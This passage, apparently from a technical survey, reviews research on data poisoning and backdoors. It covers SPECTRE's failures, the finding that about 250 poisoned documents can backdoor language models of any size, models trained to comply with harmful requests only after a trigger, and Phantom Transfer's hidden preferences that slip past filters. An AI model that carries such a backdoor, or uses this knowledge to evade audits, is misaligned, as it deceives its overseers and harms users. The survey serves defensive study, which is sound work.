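*Backdoor Attacks Against Dataset Distillation* (2023) later tested SPECTRE on an attack against distilled data sets, small synthetic sets that stand in for much larger ones. SPECTRE detected the poison in some cases, including one with photographs of house numbers, but could not separate poisoned samples from clean ones on CIFAR-10.

Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) explain in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* why such failures are to be expected. SPECTRE and similar defences assume that poisoned and clean examples are separable in the network's representations, and the paper cites attacks that succeed by deliberately breaking this assumption. Khaddaj and colleagues argue more broadly that, without some assumption about the data or the attack, a trigger is no different from a rare natural feature. They pasted hats onto pictures of cats in ImageNet, producing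 unusual images whose original labels were still correct. Models trained on these images tended to classify other images as cats when a hat was added.

Some backdoors arise without an attacker. Khaddaj and colleagues found that adding a tennis ball to an ImageNet picture can make an ordinary model classify the whole picture as a tennis ball. Because this weakness exists at ε = 0, proving that a data set contains no poison would not rule it out.

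Khaddaj and colleagues instead assume that the trigger is the strongest feature in the data. They measure a feature's strength by how much adding one more example with that feature to the training set changes the model's output on examples that have it. If a natural feature were stronger than the trigger, it would make a better backdoor, so there would be little reason to single out the trigger. Their method worked against a range of standard attacks, but measuring strength directly takes a lot of computation. For one illustration, they trained 100,000 models on random halves of a poisoned data set.

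### Language models and the number of poisoned documents

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained language models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch, giving larger models proportionally more text. They tried to plant a backdoor that would make a model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. The backdoor worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, even though the largest model saw more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. It did not work with 100 documents.

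The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training text for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. With the largest model's fraction as ε, the floor for the mean of Gaussian data would be about two millionths of a standard deviation, and the √ε for data with bounded covariance would be about 0.001. The documents still installed the backdoor, although the same fraction of contamination would be too small to matter for an estimated mean.

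Souly and colleagues found the same pattern when they fine-tuned models to comply with harmful requests only when a trigger was present. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference to how many poisoned examples were needed. They suspect that a model needs a certain number of training steps on poisoned data to learn the behaviour. This fits the example of the weight v, where clean data neither taught the model about the trigger nor corrected what it had learned from the poison.

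The finding need not conflict with the lethal dose conjecture, in which the tolerable number of poisoned examples grows with N, because the conjecture is about the best possible defence and Souly and colleagues trained ordinary models without one. A defence that takes a vote among many models could in principle benefit from more data, but each model would train on only a small part of it, which is a serious drawback for a language model.

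The experiments covered only a few simple behaviours. In one experiment, further training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor. Souly and colleagues did not test whether backdoors from pretraining survive later safety training. Within these limits, the number of poisoned documents is a better measure of risk than ε. Doubling the amount of text from the open web halves ε for a fixed number of poisoned documents, but does not make the attack less effective.

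*Phantom Transfer* found the opposite for a different kind of poison, whose effect depended on the percentage of poisoned examples rather than their number. Draganov and colleagues told one model to favour a target, such as the United Kingdom, while writing short answers to ordinary prompts. They discarded every answer that visibly referred to the target and trained other models on the rest, and those models still acquired the preference. A training set with 2,000 poisoned and 3,000 clean examples was about as effective as one with 4,000 poisoned and 6,000 clean examples.

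One plausible reason for the difference is that clean data can counteract a general preference but not a response to a trigger they never contain. Neither paper tests this. Clean answers reflect the model's usual preferences and pull it back towards them, much as clean gradients do when the loss has curvature. For poison that instils a general preference, ε remains a sensible measure of strength, although the poison may still be hard to find.

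SPECTRE was one of the defences that failed against *Phantom Transfer*. After it filtered the data, the trained model named the attacker's target in 36% to 82% of answers, depending on the target, compared with 36% to 78% after a random 10% of the data was removed. This is a poor test of robust statistics, however, because these fully poisoned data sets had no clean majority. Questioning the trained model directly worked better. A judge model flagged a problem in every evaluation, compared with 30% of evaluations of a clean model. Questioning worked much less well when the preference appeared only after a trigger, because an auditor is unlikely to ask a question that contains the trigger.

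Averages can reveal this poison even though single examples do not. In *Towards Identifying the Dataset Biases Causing Phantom Transfer*, Jürß and Liò (2026) turned each answer into an embedding and subtracted the embedding of a clean model's answer to the same prompt. They averaged the differences over the data set and looked for the words closest to the result. When the reference was a clean version of the model that wrote the poison, a word related to the hidden target appeared among the 20 closest in 97% of cases, and words related to other targets appeared in 7%. With other models as the reference, the figures were 57% and 11%. The method often found only the general topic, such as religion instead of Catholicism, and it cannot show whether the data favour or oppose the target.

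Jürß and Liò also used only fully poisoned data sets. If 5% of the answers were poisoned, the average would shift by a twentieth as much, and detecting the shift with the same confidence would take about 400 times as many answers. The clean reference answers would also have to be accurate enough that their errors did not hide such a small shift.
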